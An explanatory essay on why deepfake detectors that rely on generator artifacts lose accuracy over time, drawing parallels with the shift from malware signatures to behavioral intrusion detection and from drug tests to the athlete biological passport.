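# Why detectors built on generator artifacts decay, and what lasts longer

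## What detectors measure and how they lose accuracy

Synthetic media are images, video and audio generated or altered by software, called a generator. A detector is a program that estimates whether a file came from a generator. Many detectors rely on artifacts, which are measurable flaws or traces left by the way a fake was made, regardless of what it shows. These detectors can work very well but soon stop working. Decay is the loss of accuracy in an unchanged detector as the fakes it must detect change. For example, Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, built a detector on the observation that faces in fake videos did not blink. About a year later, Lyu wrote in The Conversation, in *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them*, that the latest deepfakes (fake videos of real people) had "adapted".

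### Scores and thresholds

A detector typically scores each item by how closely it resembles the fakes in the detector's training data. Somebody chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every item that scores above it. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the choice of threshold as part of evaluating a detector because a flag can lead to human review, takedown or a ban on posting, depending on the setting.

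Recall and the false positive rate describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. Recall is the share of fakes it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items it flags as fake. For example, a detector might give four fakes the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five genuine photographs the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches three of the four fakes, a recall of 75%, and flags one of the five genuine photographs, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers recall to 50%.

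AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC) measures how well the scores rank items, whatever the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores above a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the fake scores higher in seventeen of the twenty possible pairs of one fake and one genuine photograph, so the AUC is 0.85.

A detector with a good AUC can still miss many fakes when the false positive rate is kept low, as it must be when screening large volumes of material. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of roughly 0.9 for images and 0.8 for video on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of fakes found in circulation. At a 1% false positive rate, the same system caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos.

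### When fakes are rare

Suppose that 1 item in 1,000 is fake, and that a detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 items, 100 are fake and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine items. Only 99 of its 1,098 flags are correct, or about 9%. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, give the general formula, here in words, with p for the share of fakes among all items:

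share of flags that are correct = (p × recall) ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

When p is small, the false positive rate affects the figure in the example more than recall does. Perfect recall would leave it at about 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, twenty of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught all twenty would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to soon ignore them all. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggests that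 deepfakes may be even rarer, with less than one for every million real videos in realistic conditions. At one in a million, the detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each fake it caught.

Test collections usually contain far more fakes than that, which can make a bad detector look accurate. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of commercial and open-source detectors, 79% of the images are fake, so a program that labels every image fake is right 79% of the time. Two of the open-source detectors labeled nearly every image fake.

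Decay is also hard to notice from the flags alone, because the number of flags falls both when recall falls and when there are fewer fakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) faces this problem when estimating how much web text comes from AI, since it applies unchanged detectors to pages that increasingly come from newer generators. In the smallest subdivisions of its data, a change in the detectors' accuracy looks identical to a change in the amount of AI text, so its statistical model has to assume that accuracy changes in the same way across whole groups of pages.

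### Three kinds of evidence

Behind the score there is some piece of evidence, and how long a detector lasts depends heavily on what kind of evidence it is.

A trace of the tool is a mark left by the particular software used. Many image generators build a picture by enlarging a smaller grid of numbers, which can leave a regular pattern in the fine detail. A malware signature, a fixed pattern that identifies a known malicious file, is the same kind of evidence. Jia and colleagues observe that the early cues for generated images often reflected the implementation behind them, so a detector could recognize one production pipeline better than synthetic images in general. *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains* (2025) notes a second weakness, which is that ordinary file compression can destroy such traces even when the generator has not changed.

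A trace of the act comes from what a person or program does, regardless of the tool. A program that steals documents has to read them and send them somewhere. Someone who puts a new face on existing footage has to fit it to the position of the head, and Lyu's 2019 article describes the distortions this fitting leaves. Different software would still have to do the fitting but might do it more cleanly, so a trace of the act can fade too. In computer security, Axelsson uses "policy detection" to mean deciding in advance what behavior is undesirable and then watching for it. He also notes that a pattern general enough to catch more variations of an attack will catch more innocent activity as well.

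Some detectors look for a change from an individual baseline, meaning what is normal for a particular person, account or machine. Axelsson calls this anomaly detection, and the early proposals he cites include looking for computer use outside normal hours and abnormal volumes of data. The biological passport in sport applies the idea to doping by tracking an athlete's blood or urine markers over time. The comparison requires no knowledge of the method behind the change, so a new method does not automatically defeat it. But it does require a history, and Axelsson notes that in many network attacks nobody has had the chance to observe the intruder beforehand. It can also flag people who have changed their habits for innocent reasons.

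A generator artifact, such as a face that never blinks, is easily mistaken for a departure from human physiology. Li and colleagues traced the missing blinks to the generator's training photographs, few of which show closed eyes. Whether the cue lasted therefore depended on what the makers of the next generator put in their training data.

### How a generator learns to match real data

Because of how developers train generators, many flaws disappear without anyone trying to remove them. A modern generator is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and training changes those values step by step to reduce some measure of error against real examples.

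The generative adversarial networks (GANs) behind the early deepfakes consist of two networks trained together. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator classifies samples as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator to make the discriminator fail more often, so a kind of detector is already part of the generator's training.

Diffusion models are trained without an opposing network. Training adds random noise to a real image in small steps until nothing of the original remains, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that leading generators of images, audio and video now use this method. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) describes the training goal as stable and similar to fitting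 a curve to data. The goal is still to match the real data as a whole. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that in one version of the method, the network learns, at every level of noise, in which direction to change a sample to make it more likely to occur among real ones.

In both procedures, the measure of error can respond to many differences from the real data, including ones that no detector designer has noticed yet, so nobody has to list the flaws to fix. If the training videos contain blinks, a generator that never shows closed eyes makes avoidable errors, which training tends to reduce. A developer who only wants better pictures may therefore remove a cue that a detector relies on.

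The process is uneven, however. A network trained on photographs without closed eyes cannot learn to depict blinking. Other traces come from the structure of the network and survive a good deal of training; *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) cites findings that the usual steps for enlarging an image often still leave a trace in its fine detail. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) found that a diffusion model's small pictures of clothing and handwritten characters were nearly indistinguishable from real ones, but that flaws remained visible in more complex images and detectors did better as resolution rose. *REALIS* (2026), which compares generators on identical prompts, concludes that automated ratings of image quality do not directly indicate how hard an image is to detect.

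If generators did match real data completely, no detector could work. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) puts this into a formula, for text. Let TV be the total variation distance between generated and human text, which runs from 0 when the two distributions are identical to 1 when they do not overlap at all. The best possible detector then has

AUC = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A distance of 0.5 limits AUC to 0.875, and a distance of 0.1 limits it to 0.595. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that this ceiling applies to a single sample. As the number of independent samples from one source grows, the distance between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast, so detection stays possible as long as any difference remains. This result is compatible with the ceiling, but it helps only someone who has many samples and knows that they share a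 source. Its ideal detector also compares how probable the samples are under each distribution, and nobody outside the developer is likely to know those probabilities for a generator released last week.

### Drift and adaptation

Drift is change in the fakes that happens for reasons unrelated to the detector. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) examines a simple case, in which someone who makes synthetic art switches to a newer public generator. A detector with a fixed threshold and no labeled images from the new generator misses a substantial fraction of the new images. The result resembles evasion, although the artist may not know the detector exists.

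Adaptation is change that someone makes, or that selection favors, because it avoids detection. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) calls the deliberate kind "adversarial drift", in which only the malicious items change, the change depends on the classifier in use, and its purpose is to defeat that classifier. Selection can produce adaptation even when nobody understands the detector. For example, a spammer can post a hundred fakes and then copy the ones that stayed up, without knowing how the rest were detected.

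Training a generator to fool one detector (adaptation) can also remove flaws that another detector relies on (drift). *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained an image generator to avoid the oily skin and over-smooth faces typical of AI pictures, rewarding it for following the prompt and for producing images that two detectors rated as real. The results were then scored with Effort, a detector not used in the training. Effort's average "real" rating, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 14.9 to 31.7. When the same generator was trained on measures of human preference instead, the rating fell to 12.8 with one measure and 11.5 with another, so further training alone does not explain the gain. Effort still rated the average image as more likely fake than real, but some of the flaws it relied on had disappeared without anyone targeting them.

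Keeping a detector's workings secret may slow adaptation but does not reduce drift. Tests on the newest public generators will reveal drift, but to learn about adaptation, someone has to try to beat the detector. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* recommends evaluations that include such attempts.

### Outdated thresholds and lost rankings

Under drift or adaptation, a detector can fail in two ways that need different repairs. Suppose that in the earlier nine-item example, a new generator's four fakes score 0.49, 0.48, 0.45 and 0.3. With the threshold still at 0.5, recall falls from 75% to zero. The AUC falls only from 0.85 to 0.75, because most fakes still score above most genuine photographs. Lowering the threshold to 0.42 restores recall to 75%, still with one false alarm.

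In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) trained a video detector on one set of deepfakes and tested it on a set they describe as six months newer. Recall on fakes fell from 98.7% to 64.2%, and AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.902. The detector still passed 95.8% of genuine videos, down from 97.3%. Much of the decline came from new fakes scoring below the old threshold, but the ranking also got worse. The chance that a genuine video outscored a fake rose from about 3 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

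Other detectors can hardly rank fakes above real images at all, so a new threshold helps little. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested detectors on recent AI images and real smartphone photographs. Five had an AUC reliably below 0.5 on the recent material, meaning they tended to score real images above fakes. The best detector reached 0.624, but even with a new threshold fitted to modern content, it flagged 39% of the real smartphone photographs.

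Refitting a detector takes labeled examples from the new generator. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, studied this for calibration, which means that 90% of items scored 0.9 are in fact fake. Across three face-swap detectors, labels from the new generator were enough to restore calibration at any level of AUC. Without them, a correction fitted to familiar fakes failed more as AUC fell on the main detector he tested (a correlation of −0.98). The age of the generator made no further difference once he held AUC fixed. Restoring calibration does not restore a detector's ability to rank fakes above genuine items. A detector that cannot tell them apart can still be perfectly calibrated if it gives every item a probability equal to the overall share of fakes.

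## Computer security moves from signatures to behavior, 1984–2010

Antivirus companies dealt with detector decay long before deepfakes existed. Their scanners looked for the signatures of known malware (malicious software) and missed malware that contained none of them. Researchers therefore began to look at what programs do, hoping to catch new attacks. By 2010 this approach had produced good experimental results, but most antivirus detection still relied on signatures.

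### How a signature works

A program is stored on disk as a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An analyst who has captured a malware sample picks out a sequence of bytes that legitimate programs are unlikely to contain, and a scanner then flags any file that contains it. Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gives the example of an imaginary virus that puts the line 1234567 at the start of every file it infects. A scanner that refuses to run files beginning with that line stops the virus. If the virus's author changes the line to 123456, the scanner misses the virus, although it still does what it did before.

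*Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection* (Griffin, Schneider and colleagues, 2009) describes the signatures used at Symantec, an antivirus company. Most were hashes, short codes computed from a whole file, and a hash typically matched only one malware file. The paper's program, Hancock, looked for 48-byte sequences that many related malware files shared. More than 10¹¹⁵ such sequences are possible, so two programs are very unlikely to contain the same one by coincidence. A false match is more likely to occur because malware and legitimate software include the same library, a collection of ready-made code.

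Hancock therefore estimated how often each byte follows the four bytes before it in legitimate programs. It multiplied the probabilities for the 48 bytes in a candidate sequence and rejected the sequence if the result was too high. It also rejected sequences from malware files that otherwise had little in common, since these sequences probably came from a library. Symantec required a false positive rate below 0.1%.

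The same narrowness makes signatures weak against new malware. Schultz, Eskin and colleagues (2001) measured this in *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables*, using 3,265 malicious and 1,001 clean programs. They split the programs into five groups and tested each group with signatures made from the other four. The signatures caught all of the malware they were made from but only 33.75% of the unseen malware, and raised no false alarms.

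A statistical classifier that learned from byte sequences caught 97.76% of the unseen malware but flagged 6.01% of the clean programs. For uses such as a mail server, where false alarms are a serious problem, Schultz and colleagues offered a stricter setting that flagged 0.39% of clean programs and caught 65.62% of the malware, still almost twice the share that signatures caught. Their rotating test does not simulate the passage of time, so it does not measure how fast the methods decay.

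### Why no program can recognize every virus

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that infects others, meaning that it alters them so that they contain a copy of it, possibly a changed one. He conceived his first one in November 1983, as an experiment for a security seminar. In five trials on a Unix computer, it gave him full control of the system in under an hour each time. He then asked whether a program could tell viruses from all other programs, and proved that it could not:

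1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. Given any program, it always answers, correctly, either "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Somebody can then write a program, here called CV, that runs the detector on CV itself.
3. CV infects other programs if the answer is "not a virus", and infects nothing if the answer is "virus".
4. If the detector answers "virus", CV infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and the detector is wrong.
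5. If the detector answers "not a virus", CV infects other programs. It is therefore a virus, and the detector is wrong again.
6. Either answer is wrong, so the perfect detector cannot exist.

The proof shows only that no detector can be perfect. A real scanner could flag CV and accept one false alarm about a very unusual program. Cohen points out that for any particular virus, some detector can catch it, but no detector can catch them all. Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice, even if nothing can work in theory.

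Cohen extended the result to detection by behavior. A virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs, so a behavioral detector has to tell legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. His example is a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into a form the computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus. Whether it does so depends on the input, so a perfect behavioral detector would have to recognize the dangerous inputs from their appearance, which is the original problem again. Behavior-based detection therefore has no theoretical advantage over signatures, but it may have a practical one, because attackers may find it harder to change what their programs do than to change a few bytes.

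### Malware that changes its form

Cohen also described a virus that inserts random, irrelevant statements into each new copy of itself. The copies differ but infect other programs in the same way. He proved by a similar contradiction that no program can always tell whether two such versions are equivalent.

Malware authors later used this idea in two main forms. Polymorphic malware encrypts most of its code differently in each copy, so the stored bytes change while the code that eventually runs stays the same. The small decryption routine has to remain readable, but it varies too. Metamorphic malware rewrites its own code from one generation to the next, for example by replacing instructions with equivalent ones, so there is no constant code for a scanner to uncover.

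Both forms make it easy to produce files that no existing signature matches. Symantec saw more than a million distinct malware samples in 2008, more than in all previous years combined. Griffin and colleagues attribute the growth to malware that was increasingly customized, targeted and deliberately limited in distribution. With roughly one hash per new file, the signature list grew as fast as the malware, and Symantec had to send updates to hundreds of millions of users several dozen times a day.

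Defenders responded by looking for parts that had to stay the same. Polymorphic malware must decrypt itself before it can do anything, so a scanner can let it decrypt in isolation and then search the decrypted code. Some signatures combine several short fragments that need not be adjacent. Chaumette, Ly and Tabary, in *Automated Extraction of Polymorphic Virus Signatures using Abstract Interpretation*, analyzed the mutation engine, the part of a virus that generates the variations. For one class of polymorphic viruses, they could use a single sample to derive a signature that missed no variants and produced very few false positives.

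Such a signature lasts longer than a list of individual files, but it is still a trace of one tool, so another mutation engine would need another signature. Unpacking also fails on some files. Hancock made no signatures from those files, because the signatures would probably have matched the unpacking code instead of the malware inside.

### Normal behavior as a baseline

*A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, traces the field to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson, who proposed searching computer logs for misuse. According to the chapter, Dorothy Denning's 1987 journal article, *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, is widely considered the field's seminal work. Her model keeps a statistical profile of each user's past activity. It compares every new log record with the matching profile, reports anomalies and updates the profile when necessary. For example, if an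 account normally has one or two failed logins a day, fifty would be an anomaly.

The model does not depend on a particular operating system, security flaw or type of attack, so it can in principle catch a new attack. But fifty failed logins may come from a password thief or from an employee who has forgotten a password, and the profile alone is not enough to distinguish them. Because the profile is updated, an attacker may also be able to train such a system to treat illegitimate activity as normal, as Axelsson notes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

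Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to programs instead of people. Programs vary less in their behavior than people do; one that handles mail, for example, does a limited range of things in much the same way every day. The researchers monitored privileged programs, which are valuable to attackers because they can access more of the system. For each program, they recorded the order of its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. They likened this record to the immune system's sense of "self", which lets the body recognize foreign material it has never encountered.

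In a follow-up, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, illustrate the method with a normal run of seven calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

Here "open" opens a file, "read" reads from it, and "mmap" makes a file's contents available in memory. The detector slides a window of three calls along the run and stores each sequence it finds. There are five windows, but the first and last are identical, so the database has four entries. Now suppose that in a later run the sixth call is "mmap" instead of "read":

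| Calls | Normal run | Later run | In the database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | open, read, mmap | open, read, mmap | Yes |
| 2–4 | read, mmap, mmap | read, mmap, mmap | Yes |
| 3–5 | mmap, mmap, open | mmap, mmap, open | Yes |
| 4–6 | mmap, open, read | mmap, open, mmap | No |
| 5–7 | open, read, mmap | open, mmap, mmap | No |

Two of the five windows are new, a mismatch rate of 40%. Each new window differs from the nearest stored sequence in only one position, and the 1998 detector used this distance to measure how strong an anomaly was. The 1996 version stored pairs of calls and the gap between them instead of whole sequences, but it worked on the same principle, and neither version required a description of any attack.

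### What the experiments found

The main test program in 1996 was sendmail, which sends and receives email. Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as possible, producing more than 1.5 million system calls. Sendmail was so regular that they found almost no new patterns after about 3,000 calls, and with a window of six calls the database contained only about 1,500 entries. Other programs were easy to tell apart from sendmail because about 5% to 32% of their patterns were missing from its database.

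They then ran known attacks. With a window of eleven calls, one attack on sendmail produced mismatches in 5.2% of its patterns, four runs of another produced between 1.7% and 5.3%, and a third attack produced only 0.3%. An attack on the printing program lpr produced 2.2%. Two failed break-ins also produced mismatches, as did an error in which two email accounts forwarded messages to each other in a loop. Such a loop can slow computers down but is not an attack. It produced mismatches in 2.3% of patterns, more than some of the attacks did, so the size of an anomaly was a poor guide to malicious intent.

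These experiments could not measure false alarms. Forrest and colleagues had added every mismatch from their normal messages to the database, so normal mail was guaranteed to score zero. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore recorded 2,766 real print jobs on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over two weeks. With a database built from 700 jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 later jobs, or two a day. Doubling the number of jobs in the database halved the rate. However, they had only one attack to test against and had set the threshold to catch it.

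Forrest and colleagues also listed attacks that their method would probably miss. An intruder using a stolen password can get in without making any program behave strangely. Some attacks take over a file before a privileged program has restricted access to it, and the program may keep making normal calls.

A baseline can also go out of date. The database is specific to a software version, its configuration and the way people at one site use it. After an update, legitimate activity may produce sequences that the database does not contain, so the detector may start raising false alarms. An outdated signature detector, by contrast, misses malware that has changed. Forrest and colleagues had not yet provided any way for the database to change over time.

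### Imitation and false alarms

Attackers could also evade behavioral detection more directly, by disguising an intrusion as normal behavior. Wagner and Soto showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) that a sophisticated attacker could do this, and they defeated a published detector this way. Cohen had anticipated the problem in 1984. He suggested reporting events that are rare in normal use, but warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could design a virus to stay below it.

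False alarms are a problem even when nobody is trying to evade the detector. Because attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends mainly on the false positive rate, and Axelsson shows how little better recall helps. In his example of a small site with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, raising recall from 70% to 100% increases the share of correct alarms only from 58% to 66%. Anomaly detection is attractive mainly because it can catch attacks that signatures miss, but this helps little if it also produces many more false alarms.

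Research on operators of power stations, factories and ships suggested to Axelsson that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

Hofmeyr and colleagues' two false alarms a day came from monitoring a single program. At the same rate per program, staff at a site that monitored fifty programs would have to investigate a hundred false alarms a day.

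### Why few organizations used anomaly detection

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why operators rarely used machine learning to detect attacks in network traffic, despite extensive research on anomaly detection and the success of machine learning in many other fields. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks in those fields, and harder.

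Machine learning is better at recognizing things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that resemble none of them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspicious. Network traffic is also so varied that unusual but harmless events happen all the time. Errors do more harm here than in a task like recommending books, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

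Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between an anomaly and a useful report. A detector may show that a connection was unusually long, but the analyst needs to know whether it was an attack or a large backup. A signature match usually comes with the name of a known threat, so the analyst has some idea of what to do next. Finally, good test data are hard to get because real network traffic contains private information and real attackers change their methods in response to the defense.

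They did not recommend giving up on machine learning. Slides from a Stanford course summarize their advice, which includes narrowing the task, understanding what the detector can and cannot find, and preferring classification to a search for outliers. The slides also suggest using machine learning to discover which features matter, then building an ordinary detector around them. An earlier experiment supports the preference for classification. *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997) reports that a follow-up to Forrest's work learned from both normal and attacked runs of sendmail and correctly identified every abnormal run in its test set. But a detector that needs examples of attacks loses some of the independence from past attacks that made anomaly detection appealing.

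### The case for behavior-based detection

Supporters of behavior-based detection had answers to several of these objections. Hofmeyr and colleagues investigated some of their false alarms and found an unusual event behind each one. In one case lpr had run out of disk space, and in another a file it needed to print did not exist. When they built the database from the first 700 print jobs, the later jobs produced only six false alarms, three of them from the missing file. An administrator would want to know about that kind of fault even though nobody had attacked the system.

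Hofmeyr and colleagues also argued that a detector need not catch every attack if an attacker has to get past several detectors. If three independent detectors each miss 30% of attacks, only 2.7% get past all three. But false alarms add up. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate events, the three together produce about three false alarms per 100 legitimate events. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore preferred to keep each detector's false alarms low, even if it missed some attacks. The 2.7% figure assumes that the detectors miss attacks independently, which is hard to guarantee against an attacker who can study all three.

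Differences between sites might make imitation harder. Hofmeyr and colleagues compared lpr's behavior at MIT and the University of New Mexico, which ran the same program on the same operating system. The two databases of six-call sequences had only 141 in common, 29% of MIT's and 40% of New Mexico's. An attack that looks normal at one site might stand out at the other. One of the method's developers and a colleague later argued that resisting imitation was no more important than limiting false positives or catching a wide range of attacks, and that designing mainly against imitation would almost certainly compromise the other two goals.

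Axelsson acknowledged that his calculation may not apply as well to anomaly detection. He assumed that each attack affects a single event of ten log records, but someone using a stolen account might behave unusually for much longer, giving the detector more chances to catch them.

### Signatures as the first layer

By 2010, signatures still missed new malware but rarely flagged legitimate programs, while anomaly detectors could catch new attacks but also flagged harmless activity that was new or unusual. Axelsson cites 1988 proposals to combine the two, and by 2009 antivirus products typically included signatures, hand-written rules of thumb and behavioral detection. Griffin and colleagues still describe signature scanning as the dominant method, "less proactive than desired" but efficient and with very few false positives. A scanner can also check a file without running it, so signatures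 are a quick way to remove known malware before slower methods examine what is left.

Behavioral detectors could also help produce new signatures. Although normal printing looked very different at MIT and New Mexico, the attack on lpr looked almost the same. It produced 17 abnormal sequences in the MIT test and 16 in the New Mexico test, and all 16 were among the 17. Hofmeyr and colleagues suggested storing such sequences as signatures of the attack, so that a system could respond cautiously to an unknown anomaly and more aggressively to one that matched a stored signature.

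## Anti-doping moves from drug tests to the biological passport, 1997–2026

Anti-doping laboratories have had much the same problem as antivirus companies. A drug test checks for a known substance, as a signature scanner checks for known bytes, so it misses drugs that the laboratory does not know about. In 2009 sports authorities added the athlete biological passport, which compares athletes' blood with their own earlier results. This resembles Denning's profiles of computer users, but the conditions are better than in network security because officials decide when and how to take each measurement, and a panel of experts can spend time on each alarm.

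### What drug tests miss

Endurance depends heavily on how much oxygen the blood can carry. Hemoglobin, a protein in red blood cells, carries nearly all of it, so athletes can gain an advantage by adding red cells, which is called blood doping. The hormone erythropoietin (EPO) makes the body produce more red cells, and a synthetic version went on sale as a medicine in the late 1980s. According to the *American College of Sports Medicine Expert Consensus Statement* (Lewis, Mørkeberg and colleagues, 2025), synthetic EPO became the drug of choice in the 1990s, partly because no laboratory could distinguish it from the natural hormone.

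A urine test for the synthetic hormone was ready for the Sydney Olympics in 2000. The natural and synthetic hormones differ slightly in electrical charge, so a laboratory can separate them in a gel. The test works for about three days after an ordinary dose but for only 12 to 18 hours after a very small one. Krumm, Saugy and colleagues note in *Indirect biomarkers of blood doping* that red cells live for roughly 100 to 120 days, so an athlete can still benefit weeks after the test stops detecting the hormone.

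As EPO testing spread, athletes returned to an older method, blood transfusion. In 2004 researchers established a test for transfusions of donated blood. It looks for red cells whose surface markers differ from the athlete's own. Athletes then switched to storing and reinfusing their own blood, a practice that still has no direct test. In 2006 Spanish police seized hundreds of frozen blood bags and detailed transfusion calendars in an investigation called Operación Puerto.

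Drug tests also miss designer drugs that laboratories do not know exist. One was tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), a synthetic steroid that the Bay Area Laboratory Co-operative (BALCO), a company in California, supplied to athletes as "the Clear". Laboratories could not look for THG until 2003, when one of them received a sample of the drug itself.

BALCO's other product, "the Cream", defeated a urine test for testosterone doping. The test compares testosterone with epitestosterone, a related compound. The ratio is normally around 1, and a value above 4 counts as suspicious. The Cream contained both substances, so the ratio did not rise (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024, *Athlete biological passport*).

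Direct tests are sometimes ready in time to catch athletes using a new drug. Anti-doping researchers worked with drug companies on tests for new forms of EPO and kept the results secret. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a laboratory used one of these tests without warning and caught three prominent cross-country skiers. Laboratories also keep a second sample for up to ten years, so a better test may later detect doping that the first one missed.

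### A fixed limit for everyone

In 1997 the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), cycling's governing body, set a crude limit on hematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells occupy. Men above 50% and women above 47% could not start a race. Officially this "no-start rule" protected riders' health, so exceeding the limit did not count as doping.

The rule did not depend on how a rider had gained the extra cells, so it still worked when a new drug appeared. But a man with a natural hematocrit of 42% could dope until he reached 49%, and Lewis and colleagues mention concerns that the limit encouraged athletes to treat it as a target. The rule also excluded riders who had not doped. Dragčević and colleagues cite research in which 10.4% of elite male rowers and 3.9% of other men naturally had a hematocrit above 51%. People who live at high altitude often have high values too.

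Lowering the limit would have caught more doping but excluded more clean riders. No single limit could solve both problems, because blood values usually differ more between healthy people than they vary over time in one person.

### What the blood markers show

The passport relies mainly on hemoglobin concentration, in grams per liter of blood, and on the share of red cells that are reticulocytes, or newly made cells, which is typically around 1%. EPO raises this share by making the body produce more red cells. When an athlete stops taking EPO or receives a transfusion, the body has more red cells than it needs and slows production, so the share falls.

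The OFF-score combines the two measurements. *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, a review of how these two influences affect the passport, gives the formula:

OFF-score = hemoglobin in g/L − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

An athlete with 150 g/L of hemoglobin and 1.0% reticulocytes has a score of 150 − 60 × 1 = 90. If the same athlete later has 165 g/L and 0.36%, the square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so the score is 165 − 60 × 0.6 = 129. Hemoglobin has risen by only 10%, but the combination of many red cells and little new production is hard to explain by training.

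The score can fall while the athlete is still taking EPO. With hemoglobin at 160 g/L and reticulocytes at 2.25%, it would be 160 − 90 = 70, lower than before. The passport therefore has an upper and a lower limit for the score, and experts look at the order of the changes as well as their size.

Lewis and colleagues report that as the EPO test spread, abnormally high reticulocyte values became less common and abnormally low ones more common, which is what we would expect if athletes were switching from EPO to transfusions.

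### How the limits adapt to one athlete

Sottas and colleagues developed the statistical method behind the passport, called the Bayesian adaptive model. It starts with limits based on other people and gradually replaces them with limits based on the athlete. Eleftheriou, Piper and colleagues (2025), in *A multivariate Bayesian learning approach for improved detection of doping in athletes*, set out the mathematics for markers in urine. The following simplified example uses invented figures for hemoglobin:

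1. Start with the population. Suppose that the average is 148 g/L, that athletes' personal averages differ from it with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 8, and that one athlete's readings vary around the personal average with an SD of 5.
2. Calculate the range for a first test. Both kinds of variation matter, so the total SD is √(8² + 5²) = 9.4. A 99% range extends 2.58 SDs in each direction, from about 124 to 172.
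3. Estimate the athlete's personal average. Suppose that five tests average 145. The model weights the population figure by 1/8² and the athlete's figure by 5/5², so the athlete's own results now have 93% of the weight. The estimate is 145.2.
4. Calculate a new range. The personal average is still slightly uncertain, with an SD of 2.2, and the readings still vary with an SD of 5. Together these give an SD of 5.4 and a 99% range of about 131 to 159.
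5. Compare the next reading with this range. A result of 163 is too high, although it would have been unremarkable in a first test.

About 6% of clean athletes would have a first reading of 163 or more. After five tests, the chance of a reading that high from this athlete, if clean, is about 1 in 2,000.

The actual model also estimates how much each athlete's readings vary, instead of assuming the same SD for everyone. Dragčević and colleagues list its other inputs, including sex, age, ethnic origin, type of sport and exposure to altitude.

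More tests cannot narrow the range indefinitely. In the example, it will always extend about 13 g/L on each side of the athlete's average because their readings keep varying, so increases smaller than that will usually go undetected.

An athlete's baseline may also include doped values. Eleftheriou and colleagues leave flagged results out of later calculations, which stops an obvious manipulation from widening the athlete's limits. But if an athlete was already doping steadily at the first test and stayed within the population range, the model would treat the doped values as normal. Axelsson raised the same concern about intruders who gradually train an anomaly detector to accept intrusions as normal.

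### From a flag to a sanction

A 99% range produces some false alarms by design. If a clean athlete takes ten tests, there is about a 10% chance that at least one reading of a given marker falls outside the range. The software therefore only selects profiles for review.

Three experts then review the profile alongside information about illness, blood donation, travel, time at altitude, and how staff stored and transported the sample. If they conclude that doping is the likely explanation, they report an "adverse passport finding", which can lead to a disciplinary case. Athletes can offer explanations, and the experts compare these with published evidence. Some women, for example, attribute a drop in hemoglobin to heavy menstrual bleeding, but Dragčević and colleagues say the menstrual cycle has little effect on the profile.

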